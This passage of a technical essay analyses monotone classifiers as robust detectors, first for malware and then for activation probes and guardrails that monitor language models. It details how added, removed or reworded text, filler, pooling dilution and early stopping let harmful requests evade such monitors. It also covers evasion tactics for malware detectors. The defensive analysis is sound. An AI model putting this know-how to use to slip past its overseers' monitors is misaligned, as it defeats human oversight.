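0.6o + 0.4m ≥ 0.5.

Some malware has o = 0.8 and m = 0.9, so the combined score is 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.84. Its author adds harmless-looking content that lowers o to 0.05 and leaves m at 0.9. The combined score falls to 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.39, and the malware gets through because the monotone classifier's guarantee doesn't extend to the whole system.

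The combiner's weights are both positive, but that isn't enough when one of its inputs can fall. The version of DeepDrebin in which Herzog and colleagues constrained only the output layer failed for the same reason.

With the weights swapped, the combined score would be at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 even if o fell to zero, so the malware would stay flagged. More generally, suppose the combiner adds a constant b to a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, and the monotone score has a positive weight w. Additions can't clear a file if

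b + wm + (the sum of any negative weights on the other scores) ≥ τ.

The left side is the lowest combined score the attacker could reach. A designer can calculate it for any linear combiner, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to make it high. If the training data contains little padded malware, the ordinary classifier is the more accurate of the two and will probably get most of the weight.

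Parikh and colleagues' talk, which predates Defender's monotone classifiers, describes a malicious file to which one classifier gave a 0.99 probability of being malware, while three others gave it between 0.06 and 0.08. Defender's three stacked combiners gave it 0.27, 0.84 and 0.91. The third score was high enough to classify the file as malware, but the first combiner had largely discounted the 0.99.

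The talk also reports that when the team added ten classifiers with random outputs to test how robust stacking is to bad inputs, the detection rate fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%. But padding can do more damage than random noise because it can lower the scores of several ordinary classifiers at once.

Making every base classifier monotone would solve the problem if the combiner were monotone too and used no other inputs. Parikh and colleagues describe combiners with extra inputs, such as whether a particular classifier returned an answer and how far a file is from various clusters of similar files. Adding content to a file could move it closer to a cluster of harmless files, and an unconstrained combiner could then lower its score.

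Microsoft hasn't published enough detail to show whether Defender as a whole keeps the guarantee. In 2018, stacked combiners accounted for only 12% of the cloud service's blocks, so other parts of the service could evidently block files. If a monotone classifier can block a file regardless of the combiner's output, adding content to the file can't undo that detection.

A designer can ensure this by flagging a file whenever the combiner flags it or the monotone score passes a separate threshold. This is the rule Incer and colleagues tested, except that a stacked combiner replaces the ordinary classifier, so both properties still hold. A high separate threshold would keep the extra false alarms rare, but the guarantee would then cover only malware with very high monotone scores.

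## Attacks the guarantees leave open

The proof of robustness assumes that the monitor already flags the file and that attackers can only raise its feature values. Attackers can break the second assumption by lowering a feature value, or they can keep the evidence out of the features. They can also tamper with the training data or the threshold beforehand so that the monitor doesn't flag the file.

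### Evidence that attackers can remove

Lowering a feature can't raise a monotone detector's score, so an attacker who removes content from malware risks only breaking the malware. With an ordinary detector, removing the wrong content can also raise the score.

Removing a harmless feature can lower a MalSets score, although Herzog and colleagues write that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to such removals. MalSets keeps the highest value at each position, and a harmless string can supply that value. If the value is 1, the next highest is 0 and the head's weight is 2, removing the string lowers the score by 2. Herzog and colleagues leave open the problem of removing malicious features without breaking the malware.

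Incer and colleagues call a change admissible if it is easy to make and doesn't risk disrupting the malware. Their guarantee covers any number of admissible changes and nothing else, so it depends on how they sorted the features. The table gives their reasons for some of the features their monotone detector used most, along with circumstances in which each reason would stop holding:

| Feature | Times the trees used it | Why attackers can't easily lower it | When this would fail |
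|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reputation score from Symantec | 415 | A good reputation requires installations on many computers | The malware has already spread widely |
| Uses a packer | 213 | The malware needs to hide from other antivirus products | Another way of hiding works as well |
| Imports a particular library | up to 103 | The malware needs the library's functions | The same functions are available elsewhere |
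| Opens or reads a particular file | up to 66 | The access is part of what the malware does | Any other file name would do |

The reasons are expert judgments, which Incer and colleagues often word as expectations ("presumably", "we anticipate") and apply unevenly. They dropped the names of mutexes, markers that some malware uses to avoid infecting a computer twice, because malware authors can easily change the names. Many file names are just as arbitrary, but the feature with the second-largest average gain in the trees is whether a program opened one particular text file.

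Defenders can check whether such judgments are out of date by comparing new versions of known malware with older ones. If a feature that supposedly only rises has fallen in a new version that still works, the guarantee no longer covers that feature.

When attackers can swap one feature for another, merging the two helps. Incer and colleagues did this with the two ways of importing a library. The merged feature's value falls only if the attacker gives up both, but the detector can no longer tell them apart. ERDALT can learn such combinations from examples, but only for the kinds of swap in those examples.

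For features that an attacker can set to any value, a designer can limit their influence instead. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* reports what happened to its detector of Twitter spam accounts as the limit became tighter:

| Largest score change from one low-cost feature | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 3.1% |
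| 2 | 83.3% | 2.9% |

With a limit of 2, changing one such feature can't clear an account that the detector rates at least 88% likely to be spam. With a limit of 8, this protection only covers accounts rated at least 99.97% likely. The tighter limit is much more useful and lowers detection by less than three points. But the changes add up, so an attacker who changes four such features can still lower the score by 8.

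Incer and colleagues argue that retraining makes their assumption more accurate over time. Attackers first remove the features their malware can do without, so the features that remain in newer malware should be the ones it needs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the remaining features may not be enough to separate malware from harmless software. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to train detectors on altered malware, which raised false positive rates to as much as 85% for PDF files and 67% for Android apps. They explain that heavily altered malware has features close to those of harmless files. When they retrained their own network on malware with limited alterations, its false positive rate stayed at or below 0.15%.

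### Features that fall when content is added

The Twitter spam detector also shows how a monotone classifier can fail against additions. One of its features is the share of an account's tweets that contain links, and the classifier must treat a higher share as more suspicious. Suppose a spammer posts harmless tweets without links:

- Before: 50 of 100 tweets contain links, so the feature is 50%.
- After 100 more tweets: 50 of 200 contain links, so the feature is 25%.

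A spammer can halve the share of their tweets that contain links by doubling their tweet count with link-free tweets. The classifier's score can then fall even though the spammer has removed nothing. The classifier is still monotone in the share of tweets with links, but that doesn't prevent the attack because adding tweets can lower the share.

The researchers listed this feature as low-cost because they knew spammers could easily change it. They still made the classifier monotone in it, because links are suspicious. But a monotonicity constraint protects against an attacker only when it is hard to move the feature in the direction that looks less suspicious, which here means lowering the share.

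The usual remedy is to replace shares and averages with counts and totals. For example, the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues selected include the total entropy of a section, a measure of how random its bytes are. Adding bytes to a section could lower its average entropy but not its total entropy. The drawback is that counts and totals grow with program size.

A learned re-mapping can recover some fragile features. Gimenez and colleagues found that simple selection kept no features in one EMBER category, because example attacks had lowered all of them. ERDALT used 84.9% of the features in that category, partly by combining them.

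Designers can test a feature extractor before they train anything by adding varied content to many files and recording every feature that decreases. A single decrease proves that the extractor breaks the order, although finding none doesn't prove that the order is always preserved. The test should also cover any averaging or embedding inside the network, since these steps broke the order in Mal2GCN and non-negative MalConv.

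### Evidence that never reaches the monitor

A packer can compress or encrypt a program, leaving little for a static detector to analyze except the code that unpacks it. The guarantee doesn't apply because packing removes many of the original features.

Monotonicity makes this problem worse. If 0 stands for an input with no features at all, then 0 ≤ x for every input x, and so

f(0) ≤ f(x).

A monotone detector gives the lowest possible score to an input with none of the features it uses. Some apps in the Android benchmark have no strings, so the detector can't flag them unless it flags every app. An ordinary detector could learn to treat the absence of strings as suspicious.

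A designer can treat signs of hiding as a feature, as Incer and colleagues did with packers. But if a monotone detector flags a file whose only feature is a packer, it must also flag every other packed program, including legitimate ones. The packer feature is therefore better for choosing which files to examine more closely than for blocking files outright.

That closer examination can be dynamic analysis in a sandbox. Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can't easily hide its harmful behavior once it is active, but a sandbox takes more time and equipment, and some malware stays idle there. A monotone detector on the user's own computer, such as Kaspersky's, avoids the artificial environment, but some harm may occur before the score reaches the threshold.

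Evidence can also be visible in the file but missing from the detector's vocabulary. Herzog and colleagues give examples of how little a fixed list can cover. One detector kept 500 of more than 255 million byte sequences, and another kept 6,087 of more than 9 million structural paths in PDF files. Detectors can cover unfamiliar strings in several ways:

- **Hashing** assigns every possible string to one of a fixed number of bins. If a bin records only whether any of its strings is present, adding strings can't lower it, so the order survives. But harmless and malicious strings can share a bin.
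- **Abstraction** replaces specific items with broader groups, such as a function with the package it belongs to. This requires strings with a known structure, which web addresses lack.
- **A text encoder**, as in MalSets, accepts every string, but the detector may still misjudge an unfamiliar one.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence the training data may be able to poison it, changing which malware the detector flags. Incer and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. Herzog and colleagues warn that monotonicity doesn't prevent it, and that attackers could poison MalSets using harmless apps with added malicious features. Neither group tested this.

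Poisoning the training data can reduce the number of detections that the guarantee protects, even though the constraint keeps the classifier monotone whatever data it is trained on.

The monotonicity constraint may make poisoning the training data easier. Suppose the data contains 100 pieces of malware from one family, and an attacker adds 120 harmless programs that have all the features of this malware plus some others. A monotone classifier that flags any of the malware must also flag all 120 harmless programs, so it makes the fewest mistakes by missing the whole family. An unconstrained classifier could use the extra features to tell the two groups apart and still catch the family, at least until the attacker added those features to the malware.

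Giving mistakes on malware more weight makes poisoning harder. MalSets bases this weight on the ratio of harmless to malicious apps in 2021, about 8 to 1. With that weight, the attacker in the example would need more than 800 harmless programs. The monthly updates could be easier to poison, because MalSets then trains only on the 400 newly labeled apps.

Checking labels more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the contributed programs really are harmless. Defenders can instead limit how many training examples come from any one source. They can also keep a collection of confirmed malware and reject any update that stops flagging much of it. That test would catch the attack in the example, but not one aimed at malware that nobody has collected yet. Human review helps when a few entries matter a great deal, as with the list of trusted signers that Incer and colleagues used.

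### False positives that force a higher threshold

If a monitor blocks too much legitimate software, its operator will probably raise the threshold, and some malware will then get through. An attacker could cause this deliberately by spreading harmless files with suspicious features, although Incer and colleagues expect attackers to have little interest in making harmless programs look malicious. Ordinary users and developers can cause it by accident, as legitimate programs grow and gain features.

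Raising the threshold can be expensive. Incer and colleagues measured monotone classifiers at several false positive rates on their November 2013 data:

| False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92% | 61.99% |
| 0.75% | 59.21% |
| 0.56% | 55.85% |
| 0.42% | 51.43% |
| 0.33% | 45.56% |
| 0.24% | 37.19% |

Cutting false alarms to about a quarter of their original level would lower the detection rate by 25 percentage points. The guarantee holds at every threshold, but at the strictest one it covers little more than a third of the malware.

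In the same study, false positives increased quickly without any deliberate attempt to cause them. The monotone detector trained on data up to July 2013 had a false positive rate of 0.78% at first, 4.23% in November and 10.32% the following February. The ordinary detector's rate rose from 0.81% to 10.67% over the same period, so monotonicity wasn't the cause.

Under the monotonicity constraint, the developer of a wrongly flagged program can't clear it by adding documentation or other signs of harmlessness, because no addition lowers the score. The developer can only remove suspicious features or ask the operator for help.

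Retraining worked well in this case. On the February programs, the July detector caught 57.33% of malware with a false positive rate of 10.32%. A monotone detector trained on data up to February caught 56.70% with a false positive rate of 0.99%. However, retraining needs new labels and gives attackers another opportunity to poison the data.

An operator can also make exceptions for particular files, using a cryptographic fingerprint to identify each one. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so an attacker can't make malware match an exception by adding content. An exception for every program with a help file would undo the protection, because an attacker could simply add a help file. The operator can also pair the monotone detector with slower checks. The system then blocks files with very high scores immediately and sends those with moderately high scores to a sandbox or an analyst,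 so a false alarm does less harm.

### Does removal cost attackers more than addition?

Incer and colleagues hope to raise attackers' costs enough to make evasion unprofitable, but they don't claim to stop every attack. Their approach requires removal to be more expensive than addition. They expect removal to risk breaking the malware, but Chen and colleagues write that deletion is often not costly.

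The PDF experiments by Chen and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence. They attacked monotone boosted trees in several ways:

| Attack | Files that got past the detector | Still malicious? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box search for the fewest feature changes | All 3,416, with at most 15 changes each | None |
| Adaptive black-box attack | All of about 500, with at most 10 changes each | All |
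| Malicious content inserted into harmless documents | 51.2% of 250 | All |

The white-box search changed the feature lists directly, and every PDF file the researchers rebuilt from those lists had lost its exploit. This supports the view that careless removal hurts the attacker. But the adaptive attack preserved the exploit, and the easiest file needed only one feature change. Most of the added effort therefore went into designing the attack, which an attacker has to do only once and can reuse on many pieces of malware.

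The third attack inserts harmful content into a harmless document to test whether the monitor still detects it among a lot of ordinary material. The monotone trees caught 48.8% of these files, while the ordinary network caught none. A monotone detector can't score the combined file lower than the harmful content alone, as long as the insertion preserves all of that content's features.

The number of changes doesn't show that monotonicity made evasion harder. A white-box attack on the ordinary network's features needed at most 19 changes per file, compared with 15 for the monotone trees. The two attacks used different search methods, and only the attack on the trees tried to minimize the number of changes, so evading the ordinary network may take fewer than 19.

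Counting changes is also a crude way to measure how hard a detector is to evade. Evading the network that Chen and colleagues had verified for one-branch edits took about 10 times as many feature changes as evading the monotone trees, but only 3.7 times as many edits to the PDF file. Neither number measures the attacker's time or money. A better test would give skilled attackers the same malware and two detectors that differ only in the monotonicity constraint, then compare the hours they needed to evade each one.

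*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* provides some evidence that Twitter spammers have to pay to look less suspicious. In the 6,125 advertisements it uses, accounts with more followers cost more, in tiers from 500 to 250,000 followers. The detector treats accounts with fewer followers as more suspicious, so a spammer has to pay to lower their score on that feature.

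The detector also treats very short account names as less suspicious, and they add about $1,300 to the average price. But these are asking prices, and the accounts may differ in other ways that affect their value. The researchers also don't estimate how much a spammer earns from an account, so we can't tell from the prices whether the extra cost would make spam unprofitable.

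## Monitors of language models

A language model processes every word of its input, so text has no equivalent of a program's unused imports. Added words can change a request's meaning and sometimes make a harmful request harmless.

### When added words change the meaning

Suppose a monitor flags the message "Write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords." Each of these longer messages contains the same words:

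- **Negation:** "Never write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. Explain this rule to a new employee."
- **Quotation:** "A chatbot refused the request 'Write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords.' Why?"
- **Purpose:** "Write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, for our company's yearly security drill."

A classifier that is monotone in the words has to flag all three. Flagging the first two is a mistake, because a helpful answer to either is harmless.

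The stated purpose is a harder case. Anyone can type it and the monitor can't check it, so it resembles the help file that a malware author can easily add. A monitor that ignored all stated purposes would be safe from this trick, but it would block a lot of legitimate work. Alfano and colleagues point out that scanning a network or testing it for weaknesses is harmful only when the user means to attack. Even without any constraint, the classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of ordinary coding prompts, but between 4.7% and 25.5% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

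Ordering prompts by meaning instead of by words still doesn't ensure that a harm score should move in one direction along the order. Cooper and colleagues suggest an order in which later prompts contain more information or stricter constraints. In one example, "Explain this process" comes before "Explain this process safely without providing actionable steps". In another, a statement that a medication has side effects comes before one that says they are severe. The added words make the request safer in the first example but the situation more serious in the second, so a harm score shouldn't move in the same direction for both.

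### Scores for separate parts

A usable order does exist between the parts of a conversation, such as messages, segments of output, and tool calls, in which a model runs a program or fetches a web page. Let C be the set of parts so far, and let s(p) be a score that depends only on the text of part p. The monitor takes the highest score:

S(C) = max { s(p) : p in C }.

If C′ contains every part of C plus some others, then S(C) ≤ S(C′), because all the scores from C are still included. MalSets relies on the same reasoning when it pools the strings of an Android app. The part scorer s needs no constraint, so it can treat a quotation as harmless within one message, but no other message can cancel a high score.

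This guarantee depends on where one part ends and the next begins. If the monitor cuts a conversation into blocks of 100 words, adding 50 words of filler at the start moves every boundary and may split a harmful passage that used to fill one block. Dividing the conversation by message avoids this, but an attacker can put any amount of filler inside a single message. The monitor can also score every window of, say, 100 consecutive words. Filler before or after a harmful passage then leaves all of its windows intact, although filler inserted into the middle still breaks some of them.

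Scoring parts separately also misses harm that appears only when someone reads several parts together. The monitor could also score every pair of parts and take the highest score overall, and it would still be monotone. But a conversation with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, so this takes far more computation and gives the monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Why laboratories score text in context

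The previous version of Anthropic's system had one classifier for the user's input and another that read the model's output without the input. Testers got past it by splitting harmful content into harmless-looking segments, or by having the model phrase its answer to look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with one that reads each output together with the conversation before it.

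Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. That is about half the rate, but the difference could be chance, since the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 queries. Testers also took longer to find an attack that worked on all eight test questions on the new system. They found four such attacks on the old system, after 27 hours on average, and one on the new system, after 100 hours.

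OpenAI argues that a monitor for a model that works on long tasks must also assess what the model is working toward over a whole sequence of actions. Scoring each action in isolation can't show this.

The guarantee fails when the monitor scores each part in context, because added text can change a part's score. Suppose a request scores 0.9 by itself, and the threshold is 0.5. If an attacker adds a long harmless discussion of network defense before the request, the same request might score only 0.3. If nothing in the discussion scores higher, the maximum over the whole conversation is 0.3, and the monitor doesn't flag it.

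Some protection remains when the added text comes after the harmful request. In most chat models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text can't change the scores of earlier tokens or lower the highest score so far. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if their monitor flags it at any point, so the decision is monotone as text is added to the end, whatever the probe has learned. But a user can also add text before the harmful request. This can affect even a probe that reads one token at a time, because the language model has already mixed the earlier text into that token's activations.

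It isn't clear how much attackers gain from this in practice. Alfano and colleagues found that both probes and text monitors became worse at detecting harmful passages as the amount of preceding text grew. They caution that passages late in a session also differ in content, and only 29 of their sessions had a passage after more than 128,000 tokens. There is more direct evidence that probes can learn the equivalent of good words. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that classifiers trained on activations had learned to treat academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, and the researchers used this to build an attack.

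A designer could combine a monitor that reads the context with one that scores each part separately, and flag a conversation if either monitor flags it. As in the tests by Incer and colleagues, the guarantee would cover only what the second monitor flags, and the two monitors would have to share one allowance for false positives.

### More parts, more false alarms

Taking the maximum gives a harmless conversation as many chances to raise a false alarm as it has parts. If each part has a false positive rate p and the parts are independent, the rate for a conversation with n parts is

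1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds that without independence the rate can lie anywhere between p and np, here between 0.1% and 10%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. The last column of the table gives the rate per part that keeps the whole conversation at or below 0.1%, however the parts are related:

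| Parts | False alarms if independent, at 0.1% per part | Rate per part for at most 0.1% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.0001% |

False alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual conversation can set off the monitor several times. Alfano and colleagues report that, at a threshold where their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, it flagged 0.80% of the passages in harmless sessions and 5.44% of those sessions. Their figures imply about 13 passages per harmless session. If false alarms were independent and all sessions were the same length, they would affect roughly 10% of harmless sessions, nearly twice the observed share. On average, each wrongly flagged session contained about two flagged passages.

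Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds on whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. When they allowed the probe to flag only about 1% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, the share of harmful passages it caught fell from 93.1% to 65.0%. Ordinary work seems easier for the probe than their test data, which included difficult cases. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some a million tokens long, the probe flagged 0.56% at the looser threshold and 0.09% at the stricter one.

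A monitor that ranks examples well may still lack a usable threshold. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had just read a web page or file containing planted instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and the threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, counting all ten attempts together. The probe had an AUC of 92%, but at that threshold it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and considers the result insufficient evidence about the detection rate.

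Low false positive rates also take a lot of data to confirm. Using Gao's formula, a designer who wants 95% confidence that at most a share α of harmless conversations will be flagged needs at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless conversations. That is 59 for α = 5%, but 2,995 for α = 0.1%. A thousand messages from ten long conversations don't count as a thousand examples.

### What pooling does to added text

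*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to combine token scores into one score. In the following example, a harmful passage has three segments that score 1, 5 and 3, and an attacker appends segments that each score −1. The example assumes the original scores stay fixed.

| Pooling | Original | 7 segments added | 1,000 segments added |
|---|---|---|---|
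| Sum | 9 | 2 | −991 |
| Mean | 3 | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| Last segment | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 4.70 | 4.62 | 0.81 |
| Highest mean of two neighboring segments | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The softmax-weighted mean gives a segment with score s a weight proportional to eˢ, so a few low-scoring segments barely lower the mean. With a thousand of them, the small weights add up and the mean falls sharply. An attention probe also uses a weighted mean, but it learns the weights separately from the scores, so an attacker could look for text that gets a large weight and a low score.

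If no segment could score below zero, the sum would never fall either. But a harmless conversation whose segments score 0.01 each would reach 10 after a thousand segments, so a long enough conversation would cross any threshold.

Kramár and colleagues measured both problems. They surrounded short harmless coding prompts and harmful requests with harmless code. The resulting harmless prompts averaged about 900,000 tokens. They used only short prompts to train the probes in the table and choose the thresholds.

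| Pooling | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Maximum for each of several learned scores, added up | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| The same with 20 learned scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Weighted mean in windows of 10 tokens, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

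Taking the maximum over tokens prevented dilution, but with 20 learned scores the probe flagged most of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum worked much better, because one stray token could no longer trigger a flag. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further tests. It protects slightly less against dilution, since filler inserted between the harmful tokens lowers the average in each window.

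Even with better pooling, rewording helped attacks evade the probe. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks as written and 42.46% after a language model rewrote them as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### How current probes combine tokens

Alfano and colleagues compare the probes that several developers have described:

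| Developer | Score for each token | How the probe combines tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Rolling average |
| Google | Small neural network | Weighted average in windows, then maximum |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention-weighted average with decay |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent memory, updated at every token |

A rolling average falls once harmless tokens replace the harmful ones, and a recurrent memory can fade too. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI want the score to drop below the threshold when the model refuses a harmful request, so that the refusal can reach the user. A score that could never fall would block everything after the first flag. A system can use the current score to decide whether to interrupt, and it can also keep the highest score for later review.

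The training method matters for a monitor that acts on its highest score, because a harmless conversation can look suspicious for a moment, as many harmless programs did to Kaspersky's ordinary detector. Anthropic's probe avoids this partly through its training objective. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ at each position t, then weight the prediction error at that position by

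wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/T) / Σ exp(z̄ᵤ/T),

where the sum runs over all positions u, and a lower temperature T concentrates the weight on the highest scores. One confident false alarm in a long harmless exchange therefore adds a lot to the training error. Positions with low scores have almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalized for giving a low score to the harmless beginning of an exchange that later becomes harmful. In their tests, averaging and weighting together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

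Anthropic's full system isn't monotone. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe score and the classifier score are both logits, which have no lower limit, so a low enough classifier score can cancel any probe score. Stacked malware detectors have the same weakness. But this cancellation also keeps false alarms low, because the probe can pass 5.5% of traffic to the classifier while the full system refuses only 0.05%.

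### Polynomial probes

A linear probe can't represent a pair of activations that signals harm only in combination. Oldfield and colleagues add such combinations with a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts from the linear score and adds terms of higher and higher degree k:

s = w₀ + z·w + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (z·uₖᵣ)ᵏ,

where z is the averaged activation vector, each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ a learned weight. Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so the probe still works if it stops early. On a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the extra terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for some categories of harm.

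The design doesn't guarantee that the score won't fall when text is added. Averaging over tokens can dilute the signal before the polynomial is applied. The weights can have either sign, and a squared term isn't monotone even with a positive weight. For example, when z·u rises from −2 to 0, its square falls from 4 to 0.

There is no global Lipschitz bound either, because the slope of a squared term grows without limit. If z has length at most B, the slope of a term of degree k is at most

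k |λ| ‖u‖ᵏ Bᵏ⁻¹.

With |λ| = 1, ‖u‖ = 1 and B = 10, the Lipschitz constant is 1 for a linear term, 20 for a squared term and 300 for a cubed term. A margin of 3 would then give certified radii of 3, 0.15 and 0.01. A designer could limit the weights to keep the radius useful, but Oldfield and colleagues built their probe for accuracy and low compute use.

Early stopping gives attackers another opening. To save computation, the probe can stop once its estimated probability of harm is low or high enough, for example below 10% or above 90%. An attacker then only needs to get the linear part's estimate below 10% for the probe to pass the request without computing the terms that might have flagged it.

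### A statistical limit on harmful output

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, offer a guarantee of a different kind. Their system checks a language model's output while the model writes it:

1. It divides the output into claims, which are sentence-like segments that end at a full stop, a new line or a similar marker.
2. After each claim, a guardrail model scores the text so far.
3. If the guardrail isn't confident enough that the text is safe, the system deletes the latest claim and the language model writes a new one.
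4. If this keeps happening, the system disturbs the language model's stored activations to get a different continuation.

To get the guarantee, a designer runs the system on calibration prompts and measures the average risk, where an output's risk is one minus the probability the guardrail assigns to it being safe. A formula then gives an upper limit on the average risk for new prompts of the same kind. If 1,000 calibration outputs all had a measured risk of zero, the limit would be 0.30% with 95% confidence. In the experiments, measured risk stayed below the chosen limit of 10% in every certified configuration.

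This limit applies only to average risk. A system with an average risk of 0.3% might fail on three prompts in a thousand, and an attacker who finds one of them can use it every time. The limit also relies on the guardrail's own risk scores, so text that fools the guardrail counts as safe. Kang and colleagues added attack text to their test prompts, but they had optimized it against the language model, not the guardrail.

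A separate theorem, about the system without the fourth step, assumes that the guardrail is monotone, meaning that once it rejects the beginning of an output, it also rejects every continuation. Under this assumption, the outputs have the same distribution as if the language model had written many complete answers and the system had kept only those the guardrail accepts. An ordinary guardrail may not be monotone. It might reject a paragraph that states a conspiracy theory but accept the full answer once the next paragraph refutes it.

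A designer could make the assumption true by rejecting any output once the guardrail has rejected its beginning at some checkpoint. This would amount to using the running maximum again, and the output that presents a conspiracy theory and then refutes it would become a false positive.

### Monotone layers in a summarizer

Cooper and colleagues put monotone layers inside a language model itself. They used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters that reads one text and writes another. Like other transformers, it alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They replaced every feed-forward layer with

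F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah).

h is a token's internal vector, and the fixed matrix A measures it along chosen directions of meaning. The network g has only non-negative weights, and A⁺ converts its output back into an internal vector. If no measurement in Ah decreases, no measurement after the layer decreases either. Attention stays unconstrained so the model can still handle negation and contrast.

They trained the model to summarize news articles and attacked it with HotFlip, a white-box method that replaces up to five tokens per article. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts that summary:

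| Model | ROUGE-L without attack | Average loss increase under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 0.42 | 69% |
| Fine-tuned, unconstrained | 25.0 | 0.35 | 63% |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 24.2 | 0.14 | 19% |

The fairest comparison is between the two fine-tuned models. The monotone layers cut the attack success rate from 63% to 19%. They also lowered ROUGE-L by 0.8 points, but a difference that small on 200 articles could be due to chance.

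An attack counted as successful here if it raised the loss by more than 10%. The description of the setup defines success as a 10% fall in ROUGE-L instead, but the reported averages match the loss. The monotone model starts with a higher validation loss (2.54 versus 2.21), so an attack has to add slightly more to reach 10%. That explains little of the gap, since its average increase in loss was also much smaller in absolute terms.

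The larger problem is that the experiment tested summarization rather than detection. It included no harmful requests, refusals or suspicion scores, although Cooper and colleagues describe the model as more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. HotFlip also replaces words, while monotonicity in a malware detector protects against additions. Cooper and colleagues did test one additive attack, which puts a fixed string of tokens in front of every article, but it raised the loss by less than 1% on all three models, too little to show whether the constraint helps.

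Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the whole model isn't monotone either. An attention layer can turn a rise in one measurement into a fall in another before the next monotone layer receives it. DeepDrebin had the same problem when only its output layer was non-negative.

It is also unclear whether monotonicity caused the improvement. The new layers differ from the old ones in structure and starting values as well as in the signs of their weights, and the monotone model trained for seven passes over the data instead of six. A control model with the same new layers but weights of either sign would separate these effects. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with three random seeds and got identical results, but they attacked the same trained models each time, so the results don't show how much the success rate would vary if they retrained the models.

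### When weak gradients hide a weakness

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the monotone layers resist HotFlip because they weaken its gradients. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for a small change in each token's vector. HotFlip uses it to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the loss, then picks the replacement with the highest estimate:

estimated increase = (new token's vector − old token's vector) · gradient.

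The analysis assumes an activation that levels off at high values, as a sigmoid does. Almost no gradient gets through where the curve is nearly flat. If the weights are non-negative, a unit that has reached this part of the curve stays there as the measurements rise further.

But replacing a token is a large jump, and a slope can be misleading over a large distance. Take a sigmoid unit whose input is 8. Its output is 0.9997 and its slope is about 0.0003. If a replacement token lowers the input to −2, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by about 0.003, but it falls by 0.88, to 0.12. HotFlip would rank this replacement as nearly useless, although an attacker who tried it would see a large effect.

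A gradient-based attack can therefore have a low success rate either because few damaging replacements exist or because the attack can't find them. Kouzemtchenko's distilled malware detector was an example of the second, since altered apps that had fooled another network usually fooled it too. The summarization experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and Cooper and colleagues don't claim a formal certificate of robustness.

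### What an adaptive test would need

Some checks on the summarizer that need little compute would help. Without using gradients, an attacker could try many token replacements, measure the loss after each one and keep the most damaging. The attacker should get the same number of tries against both fine-tuned models, and should also test the monotone model on altered articles that fool the unconstrained one. A white-box attacker could calculate gradients with a steeper curve in place of the flat activations, then test the resulting text on the real model. The tests should also allow more and more replacements. If the gradient-based attack still fails when it can replace every token, it is probably broken.

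A test of a monitor has to use harmful requests instead of news articles, and it has to confirm that each request is still harmful after it is altered. To confirm this, Kramár and colleagues had a language model check whether the monitored model's answer to the rewritten request was harmful. Without such a check, an attack could appear to succeed by turning the request into one the monitor should pass.

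Tests of a monitor should use an attacker that knows how the monitor works and can see its scores. Few published tests of probes go this far, and Anthropic said its own early probes needed further testing with adaptive attacks. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Reflection AI's model and found that their probe would have reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so its attacks were not adapted to evade the probe.

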